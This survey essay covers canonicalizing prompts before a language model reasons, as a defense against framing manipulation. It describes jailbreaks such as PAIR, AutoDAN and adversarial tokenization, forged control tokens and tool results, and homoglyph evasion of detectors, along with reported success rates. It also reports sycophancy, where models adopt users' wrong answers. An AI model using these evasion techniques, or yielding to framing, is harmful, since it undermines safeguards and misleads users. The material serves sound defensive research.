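# Canonicalizing inputs before reasoning as a defense against framing manipulation

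## What framing manipulation is and what a canonical form would do

A large language model often answers the same question differently when the user rewords it, adds an opinion or puts it inside a story. Doing this on purpose to change the answer is called framing manipulation. One proposed defense is to canonicalize the prompt before the model starts to reason. A procedure converts the prompt into a canonical form, which is a single standard version shared by all prompts with the same meaning. Reducing 2/4, 3/6 and 50/100 to 1/2 does the same for fractions.

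Suppose four people ask a model whether water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at sea level, which it does. The first asks directly. The second adds, "I'm fairly sure it boils at the same temperature everywhere." The third has the model play a mountain guide whose apprentice wants to know. The fourth turns the question into a true-or-false statement and demands a single letter. The four prompts differ only in framing, which is everything in a prompt that could change while the underlying request and the relevant facts stay the same. A model that answers correctly all four times, whether in the guide's voice or with a single letter, is invariant to these framings.

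Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write invariance as f(g(x)) = f(x) for every x, where f is the model, x is the prompt and g is a change to the prompt that ought not to matter. They apply this to sycophancy, the habit of shifting an answer toward what the user seems to believe or want, regardless of its merits. They require the answers to x and g(x) to agree in meaning, which is more sensible than requiring the same words. They also point out that sycophancy is easy to miss because each answer can look fine by itself, and only a comparison exposes the problem. When Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, added a user's wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, untreated models adopted it 15.4% of the time.

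A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfil a request it would refuse if asked plainly. Han and colleagues class jailbreaks with sycophancy as failures of invariance, because the model stops refusing when the request is presented differently, even though the harmful intent is the same.

Prompt injection fits a little less neatly. It is text placed in material that a model reads, such as a web page or email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the model may follow instructions in an email as if they came from the user, because the email and the user's task are in the same prompt. *RAISED* (2026) aims for "invariance to the injection", meaning that the defended model should behave on the tampered material as the undefended model does on the clean material. The attacker adds a second request without changing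 the wording of the first, so a defense should hold the user's request fixed.

Benchmark sensitivity means that a model's score on a test changes with the test's wording, even without an attacker. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) measured social bias in eight models using favorably and unfavorably worded questions about the same stereotypes. On one of its benchmarks, the unfavorable wording produced twice as much measured bias on average, and up to four times as much in some categories. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) found the same problem in an older model, Llama-2-13b-chat (2023), where the best-scoring answer among equivalent prompts could get twice the quality score of the worst.

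### Goal and framing

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) represents a prompt X as S(G, F), where G is the goal (the task or information the user seeks), F is the framing, and S is whatever process combines the two into text. A prompt that states only the goal has a "null framing", F₀. In this notation, a canonicalizer would take S(G, F) and return S(G, F₀).

Farzam and colleagues add a small model of why framing works. Each task has rewards r and penalties b, with one entry per consideration, and the framing F sets the weights ω(F) on those considerations. The language model complies when the weighted sum ω(F)·(r − b) exceeds a threshold U. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmful request scores +2 for usefulness and −3 for harm, and that the threshold is 0. Under the null framing, both weights are 1, the sum is −1, and the model refuses. A framing that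 doubles the weight on usefulness and halves the weight on harm brings the sum to 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, so the model complies even though the task is unchanged. They assume this mechanism but do not show that a language model computes such a sum.

The idea comes from psychology. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, told students about a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group, 72% preferred a program that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. A second group read about the same programs in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option, in which 400 people would die. They compared frames to viewpoints on a landscape, where changing position should not change which of two mountains looks taller.

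In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) proposed canonicalization as a remedy for framing effects but doubted that it would work. They could think of only two ways to guarantee invariance. One was to judge options purely by their expected numbers, which doesn't help when outcomes have no objective measure. The other was a procedure that turns equivalent versions of a problem into "the same canonical representation". Business students already get advice of this kind when they are told to think in total assets rather than gains and losses, but Kahneman and Tversky thought it easier to give than to follow. For the disease problem, they could not say whether the standard version should count all deaths, deaths from disease, or only deaths from this disease.

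People canonicalize some things without effort. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) observes that a white circle seen at an angle in dim light still looks round and white, and that listeners quickly forget whether a sentence was active or passive. People do not automatically canonicalize the options they choose between. Similarly, software that rewrites prompts can probably standardize grammar and spelling easily, but will have more trouble when the wording changes which considerations stand out.

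How cleanly a prompt's goal can be separated from its framing is an open question. Framing theory distinguishes equivalency frames, which restate the same facts (90% survival or 10% mortality), from emphasis frames, which direct attention to different considerations. Only equivalency frames are strictly equivalent, and a role-play wrapped around a request looks more like an emphasis frame. Farzam and colleagues also concede that many combinations of goal and framing don't form a coherent prompt, so the two are not independent.

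Their measurements also suggest that goal and framing are only partly separable. They trained a small network to extract a goal signal and a framing signal from a language model's internal states. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the goal explained 30% of the variance in the goal signal but also 20% of the variance in the framing signal. The framing explained 29% of the variance in the framing signal and 18% in the goal signal. That was enough separation to detect suspicious framings with 89% accuracy on this model. A rewriter, the program or model that converts a prompt to its canonical form, needs more separation because it has to remove the framing and keep the goal intact.

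### Three conditions on a canonicalizer

Write x ≡ y when two prompts are equivalent, that is, when they differ only in framing. A canonicalizer is a function c from prompts to prompts that meets three conditions:

1. If x ≡ y, then c(x) = c(y). Equivalent inputs get the same output.
2. c(x) ≡ x. The output keeps the meaning of the input.
3. c(c(x)) = c(x). A second application changes nothing.

Now put c in front of any model f, so that f answers c(x) and never sees x. If x ≡ y, condition 1 gives c(x) = c(y), and therefore f(c(x)) = f(c(y)). That is the whole proof. It makes no assumption about f, which may be as easily swayed by framing as any model ever built. (For a model that picks its words partly at random, the equation says that both prompts give the same distribution of answers.)

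The proof uses only condition 1, but that condition is not enough on its own. A program that replaces every prompt with "hello" satisfies conditions 1 and 3, and only condition 2 rules it out. Condition 3 follows from the other two, because c(x) ≡ x by condition 2, and so c(c(x)) = c(x) by condition 1. It is still a useful test, since anyone can run a rewriter twice and compare the outputs without judging which prompts are equivalent. If the second pass changes the text, condition 1 or condition 2 has failed.

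Condition 2 also means that a correct canonicalizer would not change the answers of a model that already ignores framing. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, define canonicalization for geometric data by the first two conditions and note that it leaves an already invariant function unchanged. When a real rewriter makes answers worse, either it has altered the meaning somewhere or the model was getting something useful out of the original wording.

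The canonical form then depends on the relation ≡, which the algebra doesn't supply. Arithmetic determines when two fractions are equal, but somebody has to decide when two prompts are equivalent. Tversky and Kahneman counted two descriptions as the same problem if the decision maker, on reflection, would see them that way. With a language model, it isn't obvious whose reflection should count. A user who asks for an explanation suitable for a nurse may consider the nurse part of the request, while the company running the model may consider her part of the framing. Framing can also carry information, in which case a rewriter that strips it discards evidence.

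A more technical difficulty is that if x ≡ y and y ≡ z, condition 1 forces all three prompts into one canonical form, even if nobody would call x and z equivalent. Ordinary paraphrase is not transitive, because a long series of rewordings, each harmless on its own, can turn one request into a quite different one. Whoever defines ≡ therefore has to decide where in the series equivalence ends.

### Averaging and training as alternatives

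Researchers who work with images and molecules met this problem earlier, in a setting where people mostly agree on which inputs are equivalent. A rotated photograph of a cat, for example, still shows a cat. In *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*, Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022) sort the solutions by analogy with theories of human vision. An engineer can build the network so that rotation cannot affect its output, combine the network's outputs over many rotated views, or turn the object to a standard position before processing it. People seem to use the third approach, since they take longer to match a shape the further it has been rotated. The second and third approaches have obvious counterparts for framing in text, but building the invariance into the architecture does not.

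Averaging runs the model on every variant of the input and takes the mean of the outputs. The result is invariant because the set of variants is the same whichever one you start from. Ten points in arbitrary order have 3,628,800 arrangements, so averaging over them takes that many runs, while canonicalization takes one. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) describes an intermediate approach in which the canonicalizer returns a set of standard forms. Smaller sets are better, but under added constraints some inputs have no single standard form. Nobody can list every rewording of an English request, so averaging over text means sampling a few rewrites and taking a vote, which no longer guarantees exact invariance.

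The other alternative is to train the model on many variants and hope that it learns to ignore the difference. This adds nothing to the cost of each answer but guarantees nothing either. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023) compares it with canonicalization on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| Treatment of an image classifier | Accuracy on ordinary images | Average accuracy across rotations |
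|---|---|---|
| Training on images tilted up to 10 degrees | 91.0% | 44.9% |
| Training on images at all angles | 84.6% | 81.0% |
| Learned canonicalizer in front | 83.1% | 82.9% |

The canonicalizer nearly closes the gap between the two columns. Both remedies lower performance on ordinary images by several points, for related reasons. An untrained canonicalizer at first rotates images at random, so the classifier behind it also trains on rotated images.

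Canonicalizing text may just move the problem from the target model (the model that answers the rewritten request) to the canonicalizer. This is less of a concern for pictures, where Kaba and colleagues argue that the canonicalizer can be simple because finding which way up a picture goes is much easier than saying what is in it. But a rewriter that strips the framing from a request has to understand the request, which is most of what the target model has to do. If the rewriter is itself a language model, framing can sway it too.

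### What the impossibility result means for text

Dym and colleagues proved that some common kinds of equivalence have no continuous canonicalizer, meaning one for which a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. A clock illustrates the idea. Two moments are equivalent if they fall at the same time on different days, and their canonical form is the number of hours since midnight. At 23:59 that number is almost 24, and a minute later it is 0. Starting the day at noon moves the jump to noon. No choice of canonical form removes the jump, because times of day form a circle, the canonical forms lie on a line, and a circle cannot be laid along a line without cutting it.

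Sorting is a continuous way to standardize a list of plain numbers, but not a set of points in a plane. If the points are sorted from left to right and two have almost the same horizontal position, a tiny nudge can swap their places in the list. Dym and colleagues show that no rule avoids such jumps for unordered points in two or more dimensions, or for rotations when there are at least as many points as dimensions. Putting such a canonicalizer before a smooth model makes the combined output jump too. They propose a weighted average over several standard forms, with weights that change gradually as the input changes. For ten distinct points in a plane, this needs at most 18 forms, compared with 3,628,800 for the full average.

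None of this proves that text has no canonicalizer. The theorem is about continuous spaces and reversible transformations, whereas prompts are strings of characters, and a paraphrase that drops a detail has no inverse. Once somebody has fixed a consistent ≡, a text canonicalizer is easy to define. It returns the shortest prompt in each class of equivalents and breaks ties alphabetically. That rule meets all three conditions, but it is hard to compute. The theorem also doesn't imply that a discontinuous canonicalizer fails at invariance, since sorting points from left to right, with a fixed rule for ties, still gives the same answer for every ordering of the same points.

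The concern about boundaries between canonical forms does carry over, but only by analogy. Meanings shade into one another, and a canonicalizer has to switch from one canonical form to another at some point. Near that point, changing one word can change both the canonical form and the answer. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and searches for inputs that defeat it, has good reason to look there. The analogy also gives some theoretical support to using several rewrites instead of one, since a mixture can change gradually. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) instead preserves continuity by letting the canonical form depend on the network that does the task, even for transformations that do not form a mathematical group. A rewriter built on that principle would have to be tailored to its target model.

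### Where invariance can sit

The most literal arrangement puts the rewriter before the model. The sanitiser in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, for example, is a trusted component that rewrites outside content before it enters the prompt, for instance by removing instructions. The target model never sees the original framing, and a person can check the canonical text. The drawback is extra computation and delay on every request, which *Same Question, Different Words* notes of prompt rewriting in general.

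Invariance can also come from the model's own reasoning. The model can restate the request to itself or, as in the method of Lim and colleagues, consider the opposite wording and revise its first answer. This requires no separate rewriter, but the original framing stays in the model's context and can still influence the answer.

The last place is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Consistency training, the method in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), teaches a model to treat a prompt with a misleading addition as it treats the same prompt without it. This method produces no canonical text to inspect, but developers still decide what counts as equivalent when they choose the pairs of prompts for training.

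## Normalizing characters and tokens

Whether two prompts mean the same is a matter of judgement, but whether two strings spell the same text mostly isn't, because published tables and algorithms settle nearly every case. Some steps of a canonicalizer at this level can therefore meet the three conditions exactly. A full pipeline decodes the input, standardizes its characters, replaces look-alikes, deals with invisible characters, disarms text that imitates the model's control markers, and cuts the result into tokens in the standard way. (Tokens are the numbered pieces of text that a language model reads.)

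### Decoding before checking

The same character can arrive in several encodings. In a web address, for example, ">" can be written as "%3E", so a filter that looks for ">" before decoding will miss it. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, advises programmers to decode and canonicalize input before checking whether to allow it. Its example is a program that should only open paths beginning with "/safe_dir/". The input "/safe_dir/../" passes a check for that prefix, but ".." means "go up one folder", so the canonical form is "/", the top of the file system. If the program canonicalizes first, the check rejects the input.

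With a language model, the check is often a separate filter that looks for harmful requests or injected instructions. If the filter reads the raw text and a later step standardizes the characters, an attacker can get past the filter with a spelling that it misses and the later step repairs. MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice, since the second decoding can produce something dangerous after the check.

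### Unicode normalization

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, lets some characters be written in more than one way. Ç can be a single character or a C followed by a separate cedilla, and the two should look identical. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) calls such spellings canonically equivalent. Normalization Form C (NFC) turns both into the single character. It takes every character apart as far as it can, sorts the accents into a fixed order, and puts the pieces back together. Two strings are canonically equivalent exactly when NFC gives the same result for both, and running NFC again changes nothing. NFC is therefore a true canonicalizer, with the relation ≡ defined by the Consortium's table.

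Normalization Form KC (NFKC) uses a looser relation, which also equates some characters that look different. It splits the single character "ﬁ" into "f" and "i" and turns the extra-wide letters of East Asian typography into ordinary ones. This helps a filter, but NFKC also turns i⁹ into i9, which changes the meaning of a mathematics question. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Some tokenizers, which split text into tokens, apply it anyway, and *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, notes that this discards the original characters.

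One way to avoid the damage is to keep two versions of the text. *Institutional Books* (2026), a project that cleans scanned books, applies NFC to the text it stores and uses NFKC only to decide whether two passages match. A defense could similarly give the NFKC version to the filter and the NFC version to the target model. The filter and the model would then read slightly different texts. CWE-180 is a reason to be wary of that, but here the difference mostly makes forbidden content easier to find.

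Joining two normalized strings can also produce a string that isn't normalized. A string that ends in "a" and another that begins with a combining circumflex may each be in NFC, but joining them produces â as two characters, and NFC uses one. Software that inserts a document into a prompt therefore has to normalize again, at least around the points where the strings meet.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

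The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look the same, but neither NFC nor NFKC merges them, because they are different letters. Unicode publishes a separate list of look-alikes, which covers about 6,565 characters (paultendo, *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*).

A few look-alike characters can get a text past a filter. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Without substitutions, the detector caught every sample. At a substitution rate of 5%, about 14 characters per text, 13% of samples escaped. At 20%, 41% escaped, and further substitutions made no difference. This is probably because look-alikes turn common tokens into rare ones, which the detector had learned little about. Mapping the look-alikes back to the original characters before running the detector should remove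 the effect, since it restores the original text.

Current chatbots handle look-alike characters better. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chatbots read many look-alikes as the intended character but fail on some that people read easily. But models can also read text that no look-alike table would cover. According to *À la recherche du sens perdu* (2025), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, understood English written in Byzantine musical symbols.

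The look-alike list is meant for detecting suspicious text and works poorly as a rule for rewriting it. In a Russian sentence, it would replace some Cyrillic letters with Latin ones, corrupting correctly spelled words. A safer rule changes only words that mix alphabets. The list also conflicts with NFKC on 31 characters, by paultendo's count, so the order of the two steps can change the result. For example, the long s (ſ) found in old books looks like an f, but NFKC converts it to an s.

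Smaller languages need their own normalization rules. Kikuyu, spoken in Kenya, has the vowels ĩ and ũ, which a program that strips accents would turn into i and u. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which prepared speech transcripts in Kikuyu, replaced characters only where the mapping was unambiguous and discarded a transcript rather than guess at a damaged symbol. A chat service can't discard its users' questions as freely, but it can leave doubtful characters unchanged.

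Deleting invisible characters can change a text's meaning or appearance. In Persian, an invisible character called the zero-width non-joiner is the only difference in spelling between "a letter" and "names". The Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" needs a similar character to look right. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) suggests that systems for names and addresses allow these characters only where the language requires them. Tamil uses one in a single case, and *grapheme-kit* (2026), a text-processing toolkit, removes them from Tamil text, but doing the same to Persian would change what people had asked.

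### Deleting until nothing changes

Deletion can also create the very text it is supposed to remove, a problem described in MITRE's *CWE-182*. Suppose a filter removes the word "script", which can introduce program code in a web page, and the input contains "scrscriptipt". When the filter deletes the "script" in the middle, the remaining "scr" and "ipt" join to form "script".

The filter fails the third condition on a canonicalizer, because a second pass would change the text again. Repeating the deletion until a pass changes nothing fixes this. The repetition always ends, because each pass that changes the text also shortens it. A filter with several rules has to repeat all of them together, since one deletion can create a sequence that another rule forbids. MITRE lists web servers in which removing forbidden pieces from a file path left a forbidden path.

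Repetition makes deletion safe but not harmless. The same filter turns "description" into "deion".

Escaping avoids both problems by replacing the dangerous text with a stand-in. In HTML, "<" becomes "&lt;", which a browser displays as a bracket but doesn't treat as the start of a command. Because nothing is deleted, the text on either side can't join up. But a program must escape exactly once, because a second pass turns "&lt;" into "&amp;lt;". Escaping therefore fails the test of repeated application, so it isn't a canonicalizer and belongs after the canonicalizing steps.

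### Reserved tokens

A chat model reads the system message, the user's messages and any documents as one sequence of tokens. Reserved tokens mark where each part begins and ends. Each reserved token has a spelling in ordinary characters, and a tokenizer will typically convert that spelling into the reserved token wherever it occurs, including in a web page written by a stranger. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared this to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

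The weakness is still nearly universal in open models. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) audited 256 chat tokenizers and found that all of them convert control markers in messages into reserved tokens. The usual remedy is a setting that makes the tokenizer treat special tokens in messages as plain text. This setting left 56.6% of the tokenizers vulnerable because it skips markers that the developers have not registered as special, often those for tool results and reasoning.

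Yang and colleagues propose removing the reserved tokens' spelling, so that only the software that assembles the prompt can insert them, by number, and no text in a message can produce one. They compared this "nameless" scheme with three kinds of cleaning. The first column of results gives accuracy on tasks about the markers themselves, such as copying or counting them. The other two give attack success rates when the system message states only the task.

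| Treatment of control markers in messages | Accuracy on text about markers | Forged user turn | Forged tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| Delete them | 2.2% | 74.6% | 34.0% |
| Replace them with a placeholder | 23.0% | 77.8% | 64.4% |
| Escape them with extra-wide letters | 24.1% | 94.7% | 23.8% |
| Nameless tokenization | 59.9% | 92.8% | 7.4% |

The nameless scheme preserves the text best and nearly stops forged tool results, but it hardly affects forged user turns. Models respond to anything that looks like a boundary, and even misspelled markers that never became reserved tokens succeeded 93.0% of the time. The scheme also raised the success rate of forged system messages from 46.9% to 68.0%.

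The reserved token matters more once the system message tells the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, that instruction cut the success rate of a plain-text injection to 4.1%, but a forged turn still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Nameless tokenization lowered the forged turn's success rate to 50.0%.

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of reserved tokens by giving models identical text with forged markers encoded as either reserved or ordinary tokens. With ordinary tokens, the success rate of attacks on tool-using agents was 39 to 66 percentage points lower on three of four model families. It fell only 8 points on Qwen3-8B, because the model inferred from the text, in its written reasoning, that a new turn had begun. On three of the four families, an adaptive attacker also found ordinary tokens that the model represents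 much like the reserved ones. A system can guarantee that no message contains a reserved token, but this does not ensure that the model will ignore an imitation.

The order of steps matters here too. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Qwen3 in which writing the forged markers in look-alike characters reduced attack success from 54.8% to 17.5%. A pipeline that maps look-alikes back to ordinary letters would restore those markers, so it has to neutralize them afterwards. Similarly, if a program escapes markers by writing them in fullwidth letters, applying NFKC afterwards undoes the escaping.

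An escaping rule must also cover the characters used in a model's markers, which differ between models. HTML escaping, for example, changes angle brackets but not square ones. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) counts how many markers survive escaping before it runs any model, since the count depends only on the escaping rule and the characters in the markers.

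Refusing such text outright is simpler. OpenAI's tokenizer does this by default, raising an error when a message contains a special token, as the copy of the code at GeneNetwork shows. But this also blocks people with a good reason to write about these tokens. In *Disallowed special token found*, krzysztop reports being unable to use a coding assistant on a project for learning about language models because the project's files contained special tokens. Stripping a wider range of characters does broader damage, since web addresses and file paths need them, as *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) points out.

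### Standard and non-standard tokenization

Even ordinary text can be split into tokens in many ways. Llama 3's tokenizer normally splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) note in *Adversarial Tokenization* that "peng" and "uin" is also valid. Let T be the tokenizer and d the function that turns tokens back into text, so that d(T(x)) = x for every text x. Then c(t) = T(d(t)) is a canonicalizer for token sequences. It gives the same result for any two sequences with the same text, preserves that text, and changes nothing when applied again.

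A service that accepts only text normalizes tokens automatically, because its own tokenizer splits the text. Converting tokens back to text and tokenizing them again is safe only for the content of messages. Converting a whole prompt to text erases the difference between a real reserved token and ordinary text that imitates one, so tokenizing it again can turn the imitation into a real reserved token.

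The standard tokenization matters for safety because developers train models almost entirely on it. Geh and colleagues searched for other tokenizations of harmful requests, without changing the text, and raised Llama 3's average compliance score on one test set from 0.023 to 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ordinary performance suffers less, at least in English. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that three models from 2024 kept between 73.1% and 93.4% of their performance when given randomly chosen tokenizations. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) extended the test to 27 languages and found average relative losses of 11.4% for Qwen3-8B and 9.9% for Gemma-3-12B, both released in 2025. Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces.

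The standard form isn't always the best one for the task. Llama 3.1 normally groups the digits of a long number from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

An early defense deliberately broke up the standard tokenization. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested it against jailbreaks that end in a string of gibberish found by automated search. They guessed that such strings depend on exact combinations of tokens. Tokenizers usually build tokens by merging neighboring pieces, and the defense skipped 40% of these merges at random, so "studying" might become "study" and "ing". Attack success fell from 79% to 52% on the open model Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, another open model, but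 rose from 70% to 78% on a third, Falcon.

This retokenization is the opposite of canonicalization, because it gives the same prompt a different form each time. It also made Vicuna comply with plain harmful requests more often (11% instead of 6%) and lowered its win rate on a test of general helpfulness from 54.4% to 47.6%. Paraphrasing worked better against the same attack. Later defenses combined random character changes with voting.

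Jain and colleagues speculated that training on broken-up text would teach models to refuse harmful requests in any tokenization. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. Random tokenizations cut the accuracy of a small Llama model by 29.8%, and fine-tuning on such tokenizations recovered most of the loss without hurting performance on standard ones. They did not measure refusals.

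### Why a fluent role-play gets through

In the earlier example, a user has the model play a mountain guide whose apprentice asks about boiling water. A prompt like that needs only the basic characters of an English keyboard, which no Unicode normalization form changes. It contains no look-alikes, invisible characters or control markers, and the tokenizer splits it in the standard way. The pipeline returns both this prompt and the direct question unchanged, so the target model still receives two different prompts.

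Better tables would not change this, because every step described here treats two prompts as equivalent only if they are more or less different spellings of the same text. The role-play and the direct question are different texts. Yang and colleagues tested an injected instruction in plain language, with no markers. It succeeded 62.5% of the time without a defense and at least 62.2% under each of the four defenses.

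## Rewriting a request once

Only a program that works on meaning can reduce the direct question about boiling water and the mountain-guide version to the same form. The simplest arrangement sends the user's prompt to a rewriter, usually a second language model with a short instruction to paraphrase. The target model then answers the rewritten prompt. The system either discards the original or keeps it for comparison, such as checking whether the target model refuses one version but not the other.

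The invariance proof requires the system to discard the original request, but then any mistake in the rewrite carries over into the answer. A system that keeps the original can fall back on it, but the original framing may then influence the answer.

### Paraphrase and round-trip translation

Jain and colleagues tested the simplest version in 2023. GPT-3.5 paraphrased each prompt in at most 100 tokens, and the target model saw only the paraphrase. They used the same nonsense suffix attack that they had used against retokenization. The table gives attack success rates, with the rate for plain harmful requests in the last column.

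| Target model | Suffix, no defense | Suffix, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect, but it couldn't protect a target model that already complies with plain harmful requests. Alpaca's rate fell slightly below its rate for plain requests because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase, so an attack on such a system has to get past two models.

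A year later, Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues replaced the paraphraser with Google Translate in *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024). Their system translates the prompt through three non-Indo-European languages in turn, then back into English. They expected this to turn unusual or evasive wording into common wording. In their example, "driving while under the influence" became "drunk driving", which a model can more easily recognize as a reason to refuse. The translated prompts were 6–7% shorter and contained almost 20% fewer words not on a list of 3,000 common English words.

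They tested this mainly on PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes fluent jailbreaks for another. On Vicuna, translation through a single language cut PAIR's success rate from 98% to 52%, and translation through three unrelated languages cut it to 26%. Translation is closer to canonicalization than free paraphrase is, since different evasive wordings should tend to end up as the same common term. They did not test whether equivalent prompts actually came out identical.

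### Inferring the request from the answer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, start from the model's answer instead of the user's prompt. Their method works as follows:

1. The target model drafts an answer to the original prompt. If the draft is a refusal, the system returns a refusal.
2. A second model reads only the draft and guesses which request produced it. If several requests fit, it chooses the most harmful.
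3. The system checks the guess by computing how probable the opening of the draft would be as an answer to the guessed request. If the fit is poor, the system drops the guess and gives the user the draft.
4. Otherwise the target model answers the guessed request. If it refuses, the system refuses the original prompt too. If it doesn't, the user gets the original draft.

For step 3, let O₁, …, O_N be the first N tokens of the draft and S′ the guessed request. The system computes the average of log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁) and drops the guess if the result is below −2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% per token. Without this check, wrong guesses led the system to refuse harmless requests. Vicuna's average answer quality on a ten-point scale fell from 6.80 to 6.11 without the check, and to 6.34 with it.

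The attacker writes the prompt but not the model's draft answer, which usually contains less of the prompt's story. Against AutoDAN, a genetic search that produces readable jailbreaks, backtranslation protected Vicuna 96% of the time, compared with 30% for paraphrase. Against PAIR on GPT-3.5, the figures were 88% and 78%. These rates are somewhat generous because the defense counted as failing only if a judge model gave the answer the maximum harmfulness score.

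Backtranslation recovers something like a canonical request but uses it only to decide whether to refuse. If the model doesn't refuse, the user still gets the answer to the original prompt. Suppose a user asks about the boiling point of water and adds, "I'm fairly sure it boils at the same temperature everywhere," and the model agrees. The guessed request will be harmless, so the model won't refuse it and the user will get the wrong answer. The method therefore does little against sycophancy. It also depends on a target model that refuses harmful requests when they are stated plainly, and Wang and colleagues expect it to work poorly on answers in cipher.

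### A learned rule for inserting punctuation

In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) rewrite the prompt with a fixed rule instead of a language model. The rule inserts punctuation marks before, after or around words at certain relative positions. To find it, they started with 50 random candidates and evolved them over 105 generations, keeping those that made models comply less with 230 training prompts, nearly all of them jailbreaks. The search penalized long insertions but did not measure the effect on harmless questions.

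They then applied the single resulting rule to 33 open models and 22 kinds of jailbreak. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (no help with the harmful request) to 10 (full compliance). The average fell from 6.65 to 4.48, and the share of answers scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. Answers to short harmless questions, for which a higher score is better, got slightly worse, falling from 8.62 to 8.35. Llama Guard, a separate safety filter, lowered the average for harmful requests to 1.30, but in their set-up it also blocked most of the harmless questions.

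The rule adds punctuation to a request but leaves different wordings different, and applying it again adds more punctuation, so it is not a canonicalizer. Like retokenization, it relies on jailbreaks being more fragile than ordinary questions.

Reš and colleagues tested the rule only against attackers who don't know that a defense exists. They consider it realistic that an attacker would know about the defense without knowing the exact rule, but they did not test that case. They don't claim that the rule is robust against attackers who know it, or against attacks that use automated optimization. One such attack, a random search for effective suffixes, still had a median score of 8 with the defense in place.

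Even with unaware attackers, more than a quarter of the answers remained seriously harmful. The same judge model guided the search and graded the results, so the rule may be partly tuned to that judge. Reš and colleagues did not compare the rule with punctuation inserted at random, so it is unknown how much learning the positions helps. They also did not test the rule on code, where a stray bracket can change what a program does.

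### Why nonsense breaks and stories survive

A paraphraser usually drops or garbles a nonsense suffix, which depends on its exact tokens and has no meaning to preserve. A fluent framing can survive paraphrasing because its effect comes from its meaning. If a prompt gives the model a role, a faithful paraphrase gives it the same role in other words, and a better paraphraser may do so more reliably.

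A paraphraser treats two prompts as equivalent (≡) if they tell the same story, but the defense needs them to be equivalent if they make the same request.

Results on older models fit this explanation. *MirrorShield* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used paraphrasing as a baseline for its own defense. On Mistral-7B, paraphrasing cut the success rate of nonsense suffixes from 83% to 15% and of PAIR from 75% to 43%, but of AutoDAN's readable prompts only from 77% to 63%.

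Wang and colleagues give an example of a story that survived paraphrasing. A PAIR prompt cast the model as a criminal planning a robbery and dictated the opening words of its answer. The paraphrase changed many words but kept the role, the task and the opening, and GPT-3.5 complied. Backtranslation turned the draft answer into a short request to steal, which the same model refused.

More recent evaluations are more favorable to paraphrase. In *PandaGuard*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested nine defenses on 49 models and found paraphrase among the most effective, along with SemanticSmooth, which combines the results of several rewrites. They call paraphrase a "practical middle ground" between safety, cost and quality.

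*SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, nine kinds of jailbreak succeeded an average of 34% of the time without a defense and 0.67% of the time with paraphrasing (3 of 450 attempts). AutoDAN's success rate fell from 76% to 0%, and the rate for an attack that uses nested fictional scenes fell from 42% to 0%. The rates with paraphrasing are surprisingly low if fluent framings survive it.

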